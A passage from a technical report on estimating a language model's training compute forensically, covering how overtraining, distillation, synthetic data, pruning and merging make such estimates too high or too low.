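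In the example, the loss of 1.9485 leaves 0.2585 nats after subtracting the constant of 1.69. The size term and the training term must add up to that. To find the minimum, consider making the model 1 per cent larger and training it on 1 per cent fewer tokens, which leaves 6ND almost unchanged. If this lowered the loss, the developer could have reached the same loss with less compute, so at the minimum it must make no difference. This happens when:

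α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term is 0.1167 nats and the training term is 0.1418 nats. These correspond to 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens. Training that model takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what the developer of the overtrained model used.

All the models in the next table have the same loss under the 2022 law.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP | Compared with the minimum |
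|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 265 trillion | 66,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 18 times |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.0 times |
| 14 billion | 5.0 trillion | 360 | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 times |
| 26 billion | 2.3 trillion | 89 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 times |
| 70 billion | 1.1 trillion | 16 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 times |

Moderate overtraining requires little extra compute. Reaching the same loss with a model of 14 billion parameters instead of 26 billion takes only about 16 per cent more. The compute needed rises steeply for smaller models, and a model with fewer than about 2.5 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of data. An inspector who knows the loss but not the model's size can therefore calculate a minimum for the training compute but no maximum, even if the scaling law and the recipe are exactly right.

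Access to the weights fixes this problem. The inspector counts 8 billion parameters, uses only that row, and recovers the factor of two that black-box testing misses. The resulting estimate is more accurate but somewhat less precise, since an error of 0.01 nats changes the estimate for a known size by about 43 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the minimum.

The factor of two also depends on which scaling law is used. Under the refit, the overtrained model has a loss of 2.022. The least compute that reaches this loss is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens, so the developer used 5.5 times the minimum. This larger factor is more plausible because the refit fits the 2022 experiments better.

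### Signs of overtraining

Even an inspector who has the weights can't tell from the loss whether a model had a short run with a good recipe or a long run with a poor one. The inspector could tell them apart if long training left some other mark on the model. If that mark always appeared after a certain amount of training, its absence might also give an upper bound on the number of training tokens.

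Ordinary test scores are unlikely to show whether a model was overtrained. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on varying numbers of tokens. The paper uses much smaller experiments to predict the loss of a model trained on 32 times the usual number of tokens per parameter. It also predicts the average error on a set of other tasks from the loss alone, both for this model and for one trained on the usual ratio. So overtrained models follow the same smooth curves as other models, and two models with the same loss should get similar average scores however long they were trained.

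A more promising sign appeared a year later in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Springer and colleagues took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving, but after fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3 per cent worse on several tests than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this "catastrophic overtraining".

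They traced it to the models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. In separate experiments, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged predictions more in models that had been trained for longer. An inspector with the weights could repeat this test in an afternoon and compare the damage with results from reference models whose training length is known.

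However, Springer and colleagues did not see performance fall after fine-tuning in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The smaller model began to show the effect at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. The example model is between the two, at 1,875.

Quantisation, or storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory, offers a similar test. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that the damage from quantisation rises with the number of training tokens (D) and falls with the number of parameters, each raised to a fitted power. If this held for every model, an inspector could quantise the weights, measure the damage, and solve for D without knowing how good the developer's training recipe was.

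Later work makes this look unlikely. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured the damage at hundreds of points during the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage rose early on, stayed fairly steady over some 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the final drop in learning rate, the damage was about the same in all of them.

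Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that earlier researchers mistook the effect of the learning rate on quantization error for the effect of more data. The dispute isn't fully settled. *Scaling Laws for Precision* includes a check on a 30-million-parameter model with a different learning-rate schedule, and the effect of more tokens remained. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that the error grew somewhat with training length in their smallest models and in runs that lowered the learning rate gradually throughout.

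Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in sensitivity to noise and to fine-tuning. In two open models trained mostly at a constant learning rate, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate fell. They conclude that the falling rate contributes more to the effect than the number of tokens alone does, though they note that their evidence is correlational.

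High sensitivity is therefore consistent with a long run or with a shorter one that ended in a steep drop in learning rate. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that the run was short, because developers can reduce sensitivity. In one experiment by Watts and colleagues, fine-tuning a heavily overtrained model on computer code raised its loss on general text by 0.5 nats after standard training, but by only 0.1 after sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Higher learning rates and a shorter final drop in learning rate also reduced sensitivity. Averaging several versions of a model, which some developers do anyway to improve performance, makes it less sensitive to quantisation.

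None of these signs gives an upper bound or a reliable lower bound on the number of tokens. They are best used as a reason to investigate further. For example, if a model is far more sensitive than reference models of the same size and with a similar learning-rate schedule, the inspector has grounds to ask for the training logs. Even the exact number of tokens would not give an upper bound on compute, because the developer could have calculated every update twice.

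## Distillation from a stronger model

Unlike waste, distillation usually makes a forensic estimate too high. The size of the error depends on how the student model learned and on whether the inspector wants to estimate run compute or lineage compute.

### What a student learns from

In ordinary pretraining, the training text gives one correct answer at each position. After "she poured a cup of", the text might continue with "tea", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "tea". The model needs many similar sentences to learn that "coffee" was also likely.

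A teacher model supplies the whole distribution at once. It might give "tea" 50 per cent, "coffee" 35 per cent and "sand" almost nothing. The student's loss is then

−Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible token and q is the student's. Each position now carries more information than a single word, so the student can reach a given loss with fewer tokens and less compute. Researchers haven't settled on why this works so well. Some say the relative probabilities of the wrong answers carry useful knowledge, and others that the teacher's probabilities are simply less noisy than real text.

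Developers often can't use the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher is a closed model or splits text into tokens differently. Instead, they train the student on text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did with R1's worked solutions. The student still learns from one token at a time, but the text can include reasoning that people rarely write down.

Even a developer who owns the teacher may not want to store all its probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that with a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, the probabilities take about 129 kilobytes per position, or about 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats, but giving the real next token some weight in training removed almost all of that increase.

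DistilBERT, an early language model, shows how much compute distillation can save in training the student. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Large developers now distil routinely. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a much larger one called Behemoth.

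### Apple's distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text from the C4 dataset. They used different parts of the dataset for teacher and student, and trained the students only on the teacher's probabilities.

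In one set of experiments, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes, holding the student's compute at one of four budgets. In another, they fixed the student and varied the teacher's size and training tokens within fixed compute budgets. In a third, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. They fitted a distillation law to 697 runs and an ordinary scaling law to 73 runs without a teacher. Both laws predicted the loss to within about 1 per cent.

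Only the teacher's loss mattered to the student. A small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training produced equally good students if their own losses were the same. The distillation law is:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S the number of tokens in its distillation run, and L₀ the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. The terms after the first L_T give the student's shortfall relative to its teacher. The part in square brackets increases this shortfall when the teacher is much better than the student could be alone. Past some point, a better teacher therefore produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

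The student can also outperform its teacher. In the experiments, this happened when the student was larger than a weak teacher and had enough compute, though its loss rose again towards the teacher's with still more data. An inspector therefore can't assume that the teacher was at least as good as the student.

The study's cost formula is:

C ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T) × (δ₁D_S + 3δ₂D_T)

F(N) is the number of operations per token in one forward pass, roughly 2N, so the first term is the usual 6ND for the student. The δ₁ term is the compute the teacher uses to produce probabilities for the student's training tokens. The δ₂ term is the compute used to train the teacher's N_T parameters on D_T tokens. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact formula for F that includes attention, but 2N is close enough here. Setting each δ to 0 or 1 gives four ways to count the compute.

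Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then distils it into a student with 2 billion parameters over 40 billion tokens. These sizes are within the range of the experiments. The fitted laws give a loss of 1.90 nats for the teacher and 2.155 for the student. With ordinary training on the same 40 billion tokens, the student's loss would have been 2.233.

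| What the total includes | δ₁ | δ₂ | When it applies | FLOP in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student training only | 0 | 0 | The teacher exists and its probabilities are free | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Student training and teacher inference | 1 | 0 | The teacher exists but must still process the text | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Student and teacher training | 0 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored probabilities for many students | 3.65 × 10²² |
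| All three | 1 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher for one student | 3.74 × 10²² |

A model of the student's size would need about 104 billion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, to reach a loss of 2.155 without a teacher. An inspector who knew the student's size, measured its loss perfectly and used the right ordinary scaling law would report that compute figure, which is 2.6 times the run compute but a thirtieth of the lineage compute.

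### Which way the error goes

Two of the study's results show the direction of the error. When the total excludes the teacher's compute, distillation outperforms ordinary training until the student's compute reaches a threshold, which is higher for larger students. When the total includes the teacher's training, distillation never outperforms ordinary training with the same compute, although the two converge when compute is very large.

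The second result turns an ordinary estimate into a lower bound on lineage compute. Suppose the student and its teacher together took C operations. If the developer had instead used all C operations on ordinary training of a model the student's size, that model would have been at least as good as the student. The minimum compute that ordinary training needs to match the student therefore can't exceed C. The inspector estimates this minimum, so the figure can be above the run compute but not above the lineage compute.

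One passage in the appendix appears to contradict this. It says that, even counting the teacher's training, distillation produced a student with 10 billion parameters for about half the compute of ordinary training, and one with 500 million for about three-quarters. But the main text and the paragraph just before this passage both say that ordinary training is always more efficient when the teacher's training is counted. The savings would make sense if the teacher already existed, so the statement that its training is included is probably a mistake.

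Distillation can also make an estimate too low. In the example, the laws imply that this teacher's advantage disappears at around 3 trillion tokens, far beyond the longest run in the study. A developer who trained past that point would get a worse model than ordinary training would produce, so an inspector would underestimate even the compute used in the run. The direction of the error is therefore clear only if the student stopped training before the teacher's advantage disappeared.

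The share of total compute that goes into the student's run also varies. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP for a single student of more than about 10 billion parameters, who must also train the teacher, should divide the compute roughly equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. The student's run then uses about a third of the total. For a student below 3 billion parameters and a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, most of the compute should go into the teacher.

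The lower bound rests on experiments with one family of model designs and one collection of English text, which Busbridge and colleagues had to repeat in the longest runs. A developer with a better recipe could go below the bound, as with any scaling law. The students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for students trained on teacher-written text, but they didn't test this.

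The result also applies to loss, not to benchmark scores. Most of the models scored close to chance on the harder mathematics and knowledge tests, so the study can't show how much distillation improves scores on those tests.

Finally, the bound applies to the teacher's full training compute, not a share of it. In the example, a developer who reused the teacher's stored probabilities for 50 such students and divided the teacher's compute among them would count about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for each, slightly less than the inspector's estimate. The inspector therefore could not use a bound on lineage compute to challenge the developer's accounts.

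### Small datasets, large gains in reasoning

Apple's factor of 2.6 is small compared with the effect of distillation on reasoning benchmarks. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which can perform at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time. The model's score rose from 27 to 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 49 to 57 per cent on the GPQA Diamond science test.

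At Denain's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the GPQA improvement looks like a fourfold increase in pretraining compute. If the original model saw all of Alibaba's 18 trillion tokens, pretraining it took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the inspector would infer about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. The fine-tuning added less than a thousandth of 1 per cent to the original model's compute. The new model also writes longer answers, which explains some of the gain, but that doesn't change the inspector's error.

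The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Alibaba's Qwen team first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on text from larger Qwen3 models, which brought it to 55 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 68 per cent and took 17,920 chip-hours. Further distillation, in which the model wrote its own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token, raised the score from 55 to 74 per cent and took 1,800 chip-hours.

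The student got a better result with a tenth of the chip time, but only because the team had already built the larger models. An inspector who assumed that the model had learned by reinforcement learning would overestimate this stage's compute by a factor of about ten. The ratio in FLOP could be different, because the comparison is in chip-hours and the two methods may use the chips with different efficiency.

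DeepSeek made a similar comparison with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47 per cent on the same competition after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 73 per cent when it was distilled from R1 instead. Both results suggest that distillation from a strong reasoning model improves small models much more than reinforcement learning alone, at least in mathematics.

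### When distillation fails

These successes don't mean that every distilled model gained from its teacher. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated earlier experiments and compared each student before and after distillation, which those experiments had not done.

Kajitsuka and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned them as students on teachers' solutions to mathematics problems. They compared small teachers with large ones, and teachers that wrote short solutions with teachers that wrote long ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, most students did worse than before the fine-tuning. The earlier experiments had compared teachers to find the best one, but often the student would have done better without any of them.

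Possible reasons include forgetting, a clash between the teacher's style and the student's, and solutions that were worse than the data the student had already learned from. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the question open, but models that had received fewer weight updates lost less. The result contrasts with *s1*, whose student was one of the same Qwen models. Muennighoff and colleagues used far fewer examples, chose them for difficulty and variety, and had a stronger teacher, any of which might explain the difference.

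Distillation worked better on tasks where the students were weak. Kajitsuka and colleagues selected 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles, where the teachers' average score was at least 30 points higher than the students'. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of these tasks when they compared a small teacher with a large one, and on 10 when they compared short solutions with long ones.

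They also checked whether weaker teachers produced better small students, as the capacity gap predicts. This happened on 8 of the 11 tasks in the first comparison but only 2 of the 10 in the second. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students were as good as the other's or better. Much of that advantage came from the better teacher solving more problems and so supplying more correct examples. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single run, so the counts are rough.

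*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a study of how model providers might protect their outputs, describes a student that gained almost nothing from its teacher. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with extended reasoning switched off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang trained the student three times over on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation.

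| Benchmark | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.4% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 98.8% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.44 | 8.04 | 8.20 |

The teacher scored ten points higher than the student in mathematics, but distillation did not raise the student's score. The student got 3 fewer questions right out of 500 in mathematics and 5 fewer out of 164 in programming, drops too small to show real harm. Its small gain in conversation is also doubtful, because the judge was the same model as the original student. Jiang suggests that a model gains little from distillation when the teacher is from the same family, because both were trained on similar data.

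The effect of distillation also depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student is trained on. When Jiang removed the working and trained the student on final answers alone, its mathematics score fell to 31.4 per cent, less than half its score before distillation. An inspector who estimated compute from that score would greatly underestimate it, even though the student had a good base model and a better teacher.

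Proof that a developer used a teacher therefore does not by itself justify dividing an estimate of run compute by a fixed factor. The factor could be in the thousands for reasoning benchmarks, 2.6 for loss in the Apple example, or less than 1 for a student that got worse. For a lower bound on run compute, the safest assumption is that the teacher helped as much as any known teacher has helped a comparable student.

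### Synthetic data and phi-4

A developer can also have a teacher model write much of the pretraining text. Microsoft's phi-4 is the best-known example. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Much of the data came from other models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Epoch AI's figure of 25 per cent of the pretraining compute implies that generating the data took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The pretraining run alone is below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but adding the data generation brings the total to about 1.05 × 10²⁴, just over the limit. The 25 per cent covers only generating the text, not training GPT-4o. OpenAI has never disclosed how much compute that training took, but it was probably much more than phi-4's whole run.

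Phi-4 also shows that an estimate based on benchmark scores may not be a lower bound on lineage compute. Microsoft reports that phi-4 scored 56 per cent on GPQA, against 51 per cent for GPT-4o, its main teacher. Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also scored 51 per cent in Epoch AI's tests. Using Denain's slope again, an inspector would estimate about 10²⁶ FLOP for phi-4, more than 100 times its run compute. The comparison is rough because Microsoft and Epoch AI tested their models differently, but the estimate could well be higher than the compute used for phi-4 and GPT-4o combined. This is probably partly because Microsoft designed phi-4's training data to teach the kind of reasoning that helps on such tests.

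The share is unusually high for phi-4, and it is becoming harder to define for other models. Moonshot used models to create whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes, and other developers use models to filter and rewrite human text. This work takes compute and improves the final model, but it produces little text that an inspector could count.

### Identifying the teacher

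If an inspector could identify a student model's teacher by examining the student, they could add the teacher's compute to the lineage and be more cautious about inferring compute from the student's performance. Researchers have made some progress on this, though mostly in easier settings than a real inspection.

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained students on text from known teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from a list of candidates using only what the student wrote. Shared words and phrases were unreliable, but grammatical patterns, such as a model's usual order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better. The method only works if the true teacher is on the list, which an inspector can't guarantee if a developer built a teacher in secret.

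*Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), from the software company Copyleaks, reports much lower error rates for a different task, identifying which of four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI's models) wrote a text. The system uses three classifiers and gives an answer only when all three agree. Its answers were right 99.88 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent.

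Those rates apply to identifying the model that wrote a text, not that model's teacher. When the Copyleaks team ran the system on text from DeepSeek-R1, which belongs to none of the four families, the system attributed 74 per cent of the samples to OpenAI. That share is far too high to be chance, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, because R1 could have picked up the style from OpenAI answers in its web data.

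Phi-4 is a useful check because GPT-4o is known to have written much of its training data. The three classifiers failed to agree on over 99 per cent of Phi-4's texts, so the system did not link it to OpenAI. The lack of a style match therefore does not show that a model had no teacher, though a match is a reason to ask the developer for records.

An inspector who holds the student's weights might be better able to detect distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) compares a student's weights with a suspected teacher's answers, but its experiments cover image classifiers and image generators, not language models. Watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns that a provider adds to a model's text, give stronger evidence, but only if the teacher had one when it produced the student's training text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024)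 reports that traces of the watermark remain in a student whose weights are open. With only 5 per cent of the training text watermarked, the odds of seeing such a trace by chance were below 1 in 100,000.

### What developers have disclosed about copying

The best evidence that a model was distilled from a stronger one may be the stronger model's usage records. In February 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it had found three large campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning.

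Outsiders can't check these figures, and both companies have a commercial interest in the matter. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many a rival used for training or how much its model improved.

Such copying needs little run compute. If one developer had collected all 16 million exchanges, and they averaged 5,000 tokens (a little less than the samples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students), the total would be 80 billion tokens. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on them once would take about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, well below the draft treaty's cap of 10²³ on post-training. Training it on DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The size of a campaign is a poor guide to how far it would distort a forensic estimate, since *s1* raised a model's scores substantially with only 1,000 examples.

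## Starting from existing weights

Distilling a model still requires training the student, but copying a finished model's weights requires no training. Suppose an inspector finds a model that performs as well as Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may have used a similar amount of compute, or may have downloaded Meta's weights. If they downloaded the weights, the lineage compute is still 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but their own training compute is zero. So unless the inspector can rule out copying, a model's capability gives no useful lower bound on its latest developer's training compute.

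Developers more often copy weights and then change them by training the model further, making it smaller or larger, or merging it with other models. The new training may be a tiny part of the total training compute, which is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps further training of existing models separately.

### Applying 6ND to a model with a history

An analyst who knows such a model's history might multiply six by the final number of parameters and by all the tokens used at any stage. This gives the lineage compute only if the model's size never changed. Otherwise, the analyst has to add up the stages:

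C = 6(N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + …)

The simple formula uses the final model's size for every stage of training, so its estimate is too high if that size is larger than the token-weighted average during training, and too low if it is smaller.

| Change | Earlier training | Later training | Lineage compute, FLOP | 6 × final parameters × all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 7 billion, 0.75 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
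| Enlarging | 4 billion, 10 trillion | 8 billion, 5 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Pruning | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 4 billion, 0.1 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Merging | 8 billion, 15 trillion | three copies, 1 trillion each | 8.6 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ |

The first row is a real case, Llemma. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mathematics model made by training Llama 2-7B on a further 750 billion tokens. The simple formula gives the right total for the lineage, but the further training used only 3.2 × 10²² FLOP of that total.

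In the enlarging example, each stage took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The simple formula's estimate is 50 per cent too high because it uses 8 billion parameters for the first 10 trillion tokens instead of 4 billion.

Pruning means removing the parts of a model that matter least and retraining what is left. In the example, the simple formula gives half the lineage compute. The last stage took only 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/300 of the total. If the developer used the original model as a teacher during retraining, running the teacher added 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Someone who downloaded the original model would therefore have used at most 4 × 10²¹ FLOP of their own.

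Merging usually means averaging the weights of several copies of one base model after developers have trained each copy separately. Averaging three models with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations, less than training one of them on a single token. The simple formula is correct if the analyst counts the shared base once and then adds the tokens from every copy. Counting the base and only one copy's further training gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too low, while counting the base again for each copy gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far too high.

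A developer can also enlarge a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token, by turning it into a mixture of experts. The developer copies the model's feed-forward blocks, which hold most of its parameters, to make several experts and adds a router to choose among them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version that splits each block in half, duplicates the halves, and sets the router to choose one copy of each half. The new model initially gives the same outputs as the old one and has the same number of active parameters. The simple formula therefore still gives the right total if N is the active count.

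If the experts are full-sized copies, the active parameter count rises as well. Suppose a dense model has a billion parameters, two-thirds of them in feed-forward blocks. Its developer trains it on 2 trillion tokens, converts it to eight experts with two active at a time, and trains it on another 0.6 trillion. The resulting model has about 1.7 billion active parameters and 5.7 billion in total. The lineage compute is 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, but the simple formula gives 2.6 × 10²² with the active count and 8.8 × 10²² with the total.

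A developer can also combine merging with this kind of conversion. *SPRI* (2026) describes an earlier method, Branch-Train-MiX, in which researchers train several dense models separately and use their feed-forward blocks as the experts of a new model. The new model's lineage then includes the training of every branch.

### How much pruning saves

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia used its Minitron method to cut Nemotron-4 15B down to 8 billion parameters and retrain it on 94 billion tokens. That is a fortieth of the 3.8 trillion tokens used to train Nemotron-3 8B, an older Nvidia model of the same size. Retraining took about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, while training the older model took 1.8 × 10²³. But Nvidia had trained the 15-billion-parameter parent on 8 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the pruned model's lineage compute is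 about four times that of Nemotron-3 8B.

Token counts for pruned models can leave out some of the developer's work. Nvidia pruned Llama 3.1-8B to about 4.5 billion parameters and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, according to *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024). *UniComp* (2026) puts the whole process at 194 billion tokens, because Nvidia first trained the unpruned model on 100 billion tokens to adapt it to the new data before using it as the teacher for distillation. Retraining the pruned model took 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Adapting the teacher took 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and running it during distillation took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so Nvidia's own total was 3.5 times the compute used to retrain the pruned model.

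The table gives results for this model and four later or larger ones. The FLOP figures cover only the student's retraining after pruning.

| Pruned model | Parent | Tokens | FLOP | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth (2024) | Llama 3.1-8B | 94 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 24% on GSM8K (school mathematics), about half the parent's score |
| MN-Minitron-8B (2024) | Mistral NeMo 12B | 380 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | Ahead of similar-sized models on common benchmarks |
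| Nemotron Elastic 9B and 6B (2025) | Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 110 billion for both | at most 7.9 × 10²¹ | Level with or ahead of similar-sized models |
| Ministral 3 8B (2026) | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 to 3 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ | 79.3% on MMLU-Redux (general knowledge); parent 82.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (2026) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 12 billion active | 120 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ | Average of 54.7 on nine benchmarks; parent 57.6 |

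The poor result in the first row comes from *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026). The model did even worse in programming, keeping only a third of its parent's score. Nvidia had removed half of the layers, and the released version lacked the final training stages that usually improve such skills. An inspector who relied on these tests would greatly underestimate the lineage compute.

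Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron Elastic*, trained both smaller models in a single run. They claim a 360-fold saving over training the two from scratch, which implies about 20 trillion tokens for each. Elsewhere they give the saving as up to 40-fold, without explaining the difference. Neither figure counts the training of the parent model.

The French company Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by pruning a 24-billion-parameter parent to 14 billion parameters, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, retraining at each step. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.1 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux and 5 points higher on a mathematics test. An inspector who used Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as the reference would overestimate the compute of the run that produced Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model by a factor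 of 12 to 36. The estimate might be about right for all the training behind that model, including the parent's, because training the parent would have taken as much compute as Qwen3-8B if Mistral used 12 trillion tokens.

A pruned model can also outperform its parent. Ministral 3 14B scored 68 per cent on the mathematics test and its parent scored 56 per cent, so a model's higher score doesn't rule out that it was made from a weaker one.

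Pruning can take little computing time. In its most recent case, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), Nvidia cut a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion, and the pruning and retraining took 128 chips about 64 hours. Nvidia then trained the model further and twice merged different versions of it, so one finished model can combine several kinds of warm start.

### How long the head start lasts

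The more a developer trains a copied model, the less the original weights contribute to its performance. To measure this, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model of Llama 3.1-8B's design on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters in various ways, and retrained it on 50 billion. They compared the results with models of the same reduced design that started from random weights. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

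| Pruning method | Parts removed | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Pruned start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron width | Channels within layers | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Attention heads and channels | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Wanda, unstructured | Individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

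Starting from pruned weights was better than starting from random weights by 4 to 9 points when each run used 50 billion tokens. When Xu and colleagues trained from random weights on all 250 billion tokens, the resulting model overtook both Minitron models. They conclude that a longer run from scratch can match pruning that removes whole components, but their results for FLAP are evidence against this.

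In the first row, an inspector who used the random-start models as references would place the pruned model between the two runs, at 1.4 × 10²¹ to 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The pruned model's own run used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and its lineage used 1.1 × 10²², so the estimate would be too high for the run but a valid lower bound for the lineage.

Pruning individual weights introduces another error. On the chips Xu and colleagues used, a model with half its weights set to zero ran no faster than the full model. An analyst who counted only the nonzero weights would miss about half the operations the chips performed.

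The advantage of starting from a pruned model also shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more of the model, and nearly vanished when they removed 81 per cent. *SlimQwen* (2026) reports that large mixture-of-experts models still gave a strong start after heavy pruning, so the limit on useful pruning may depend on the type of model.

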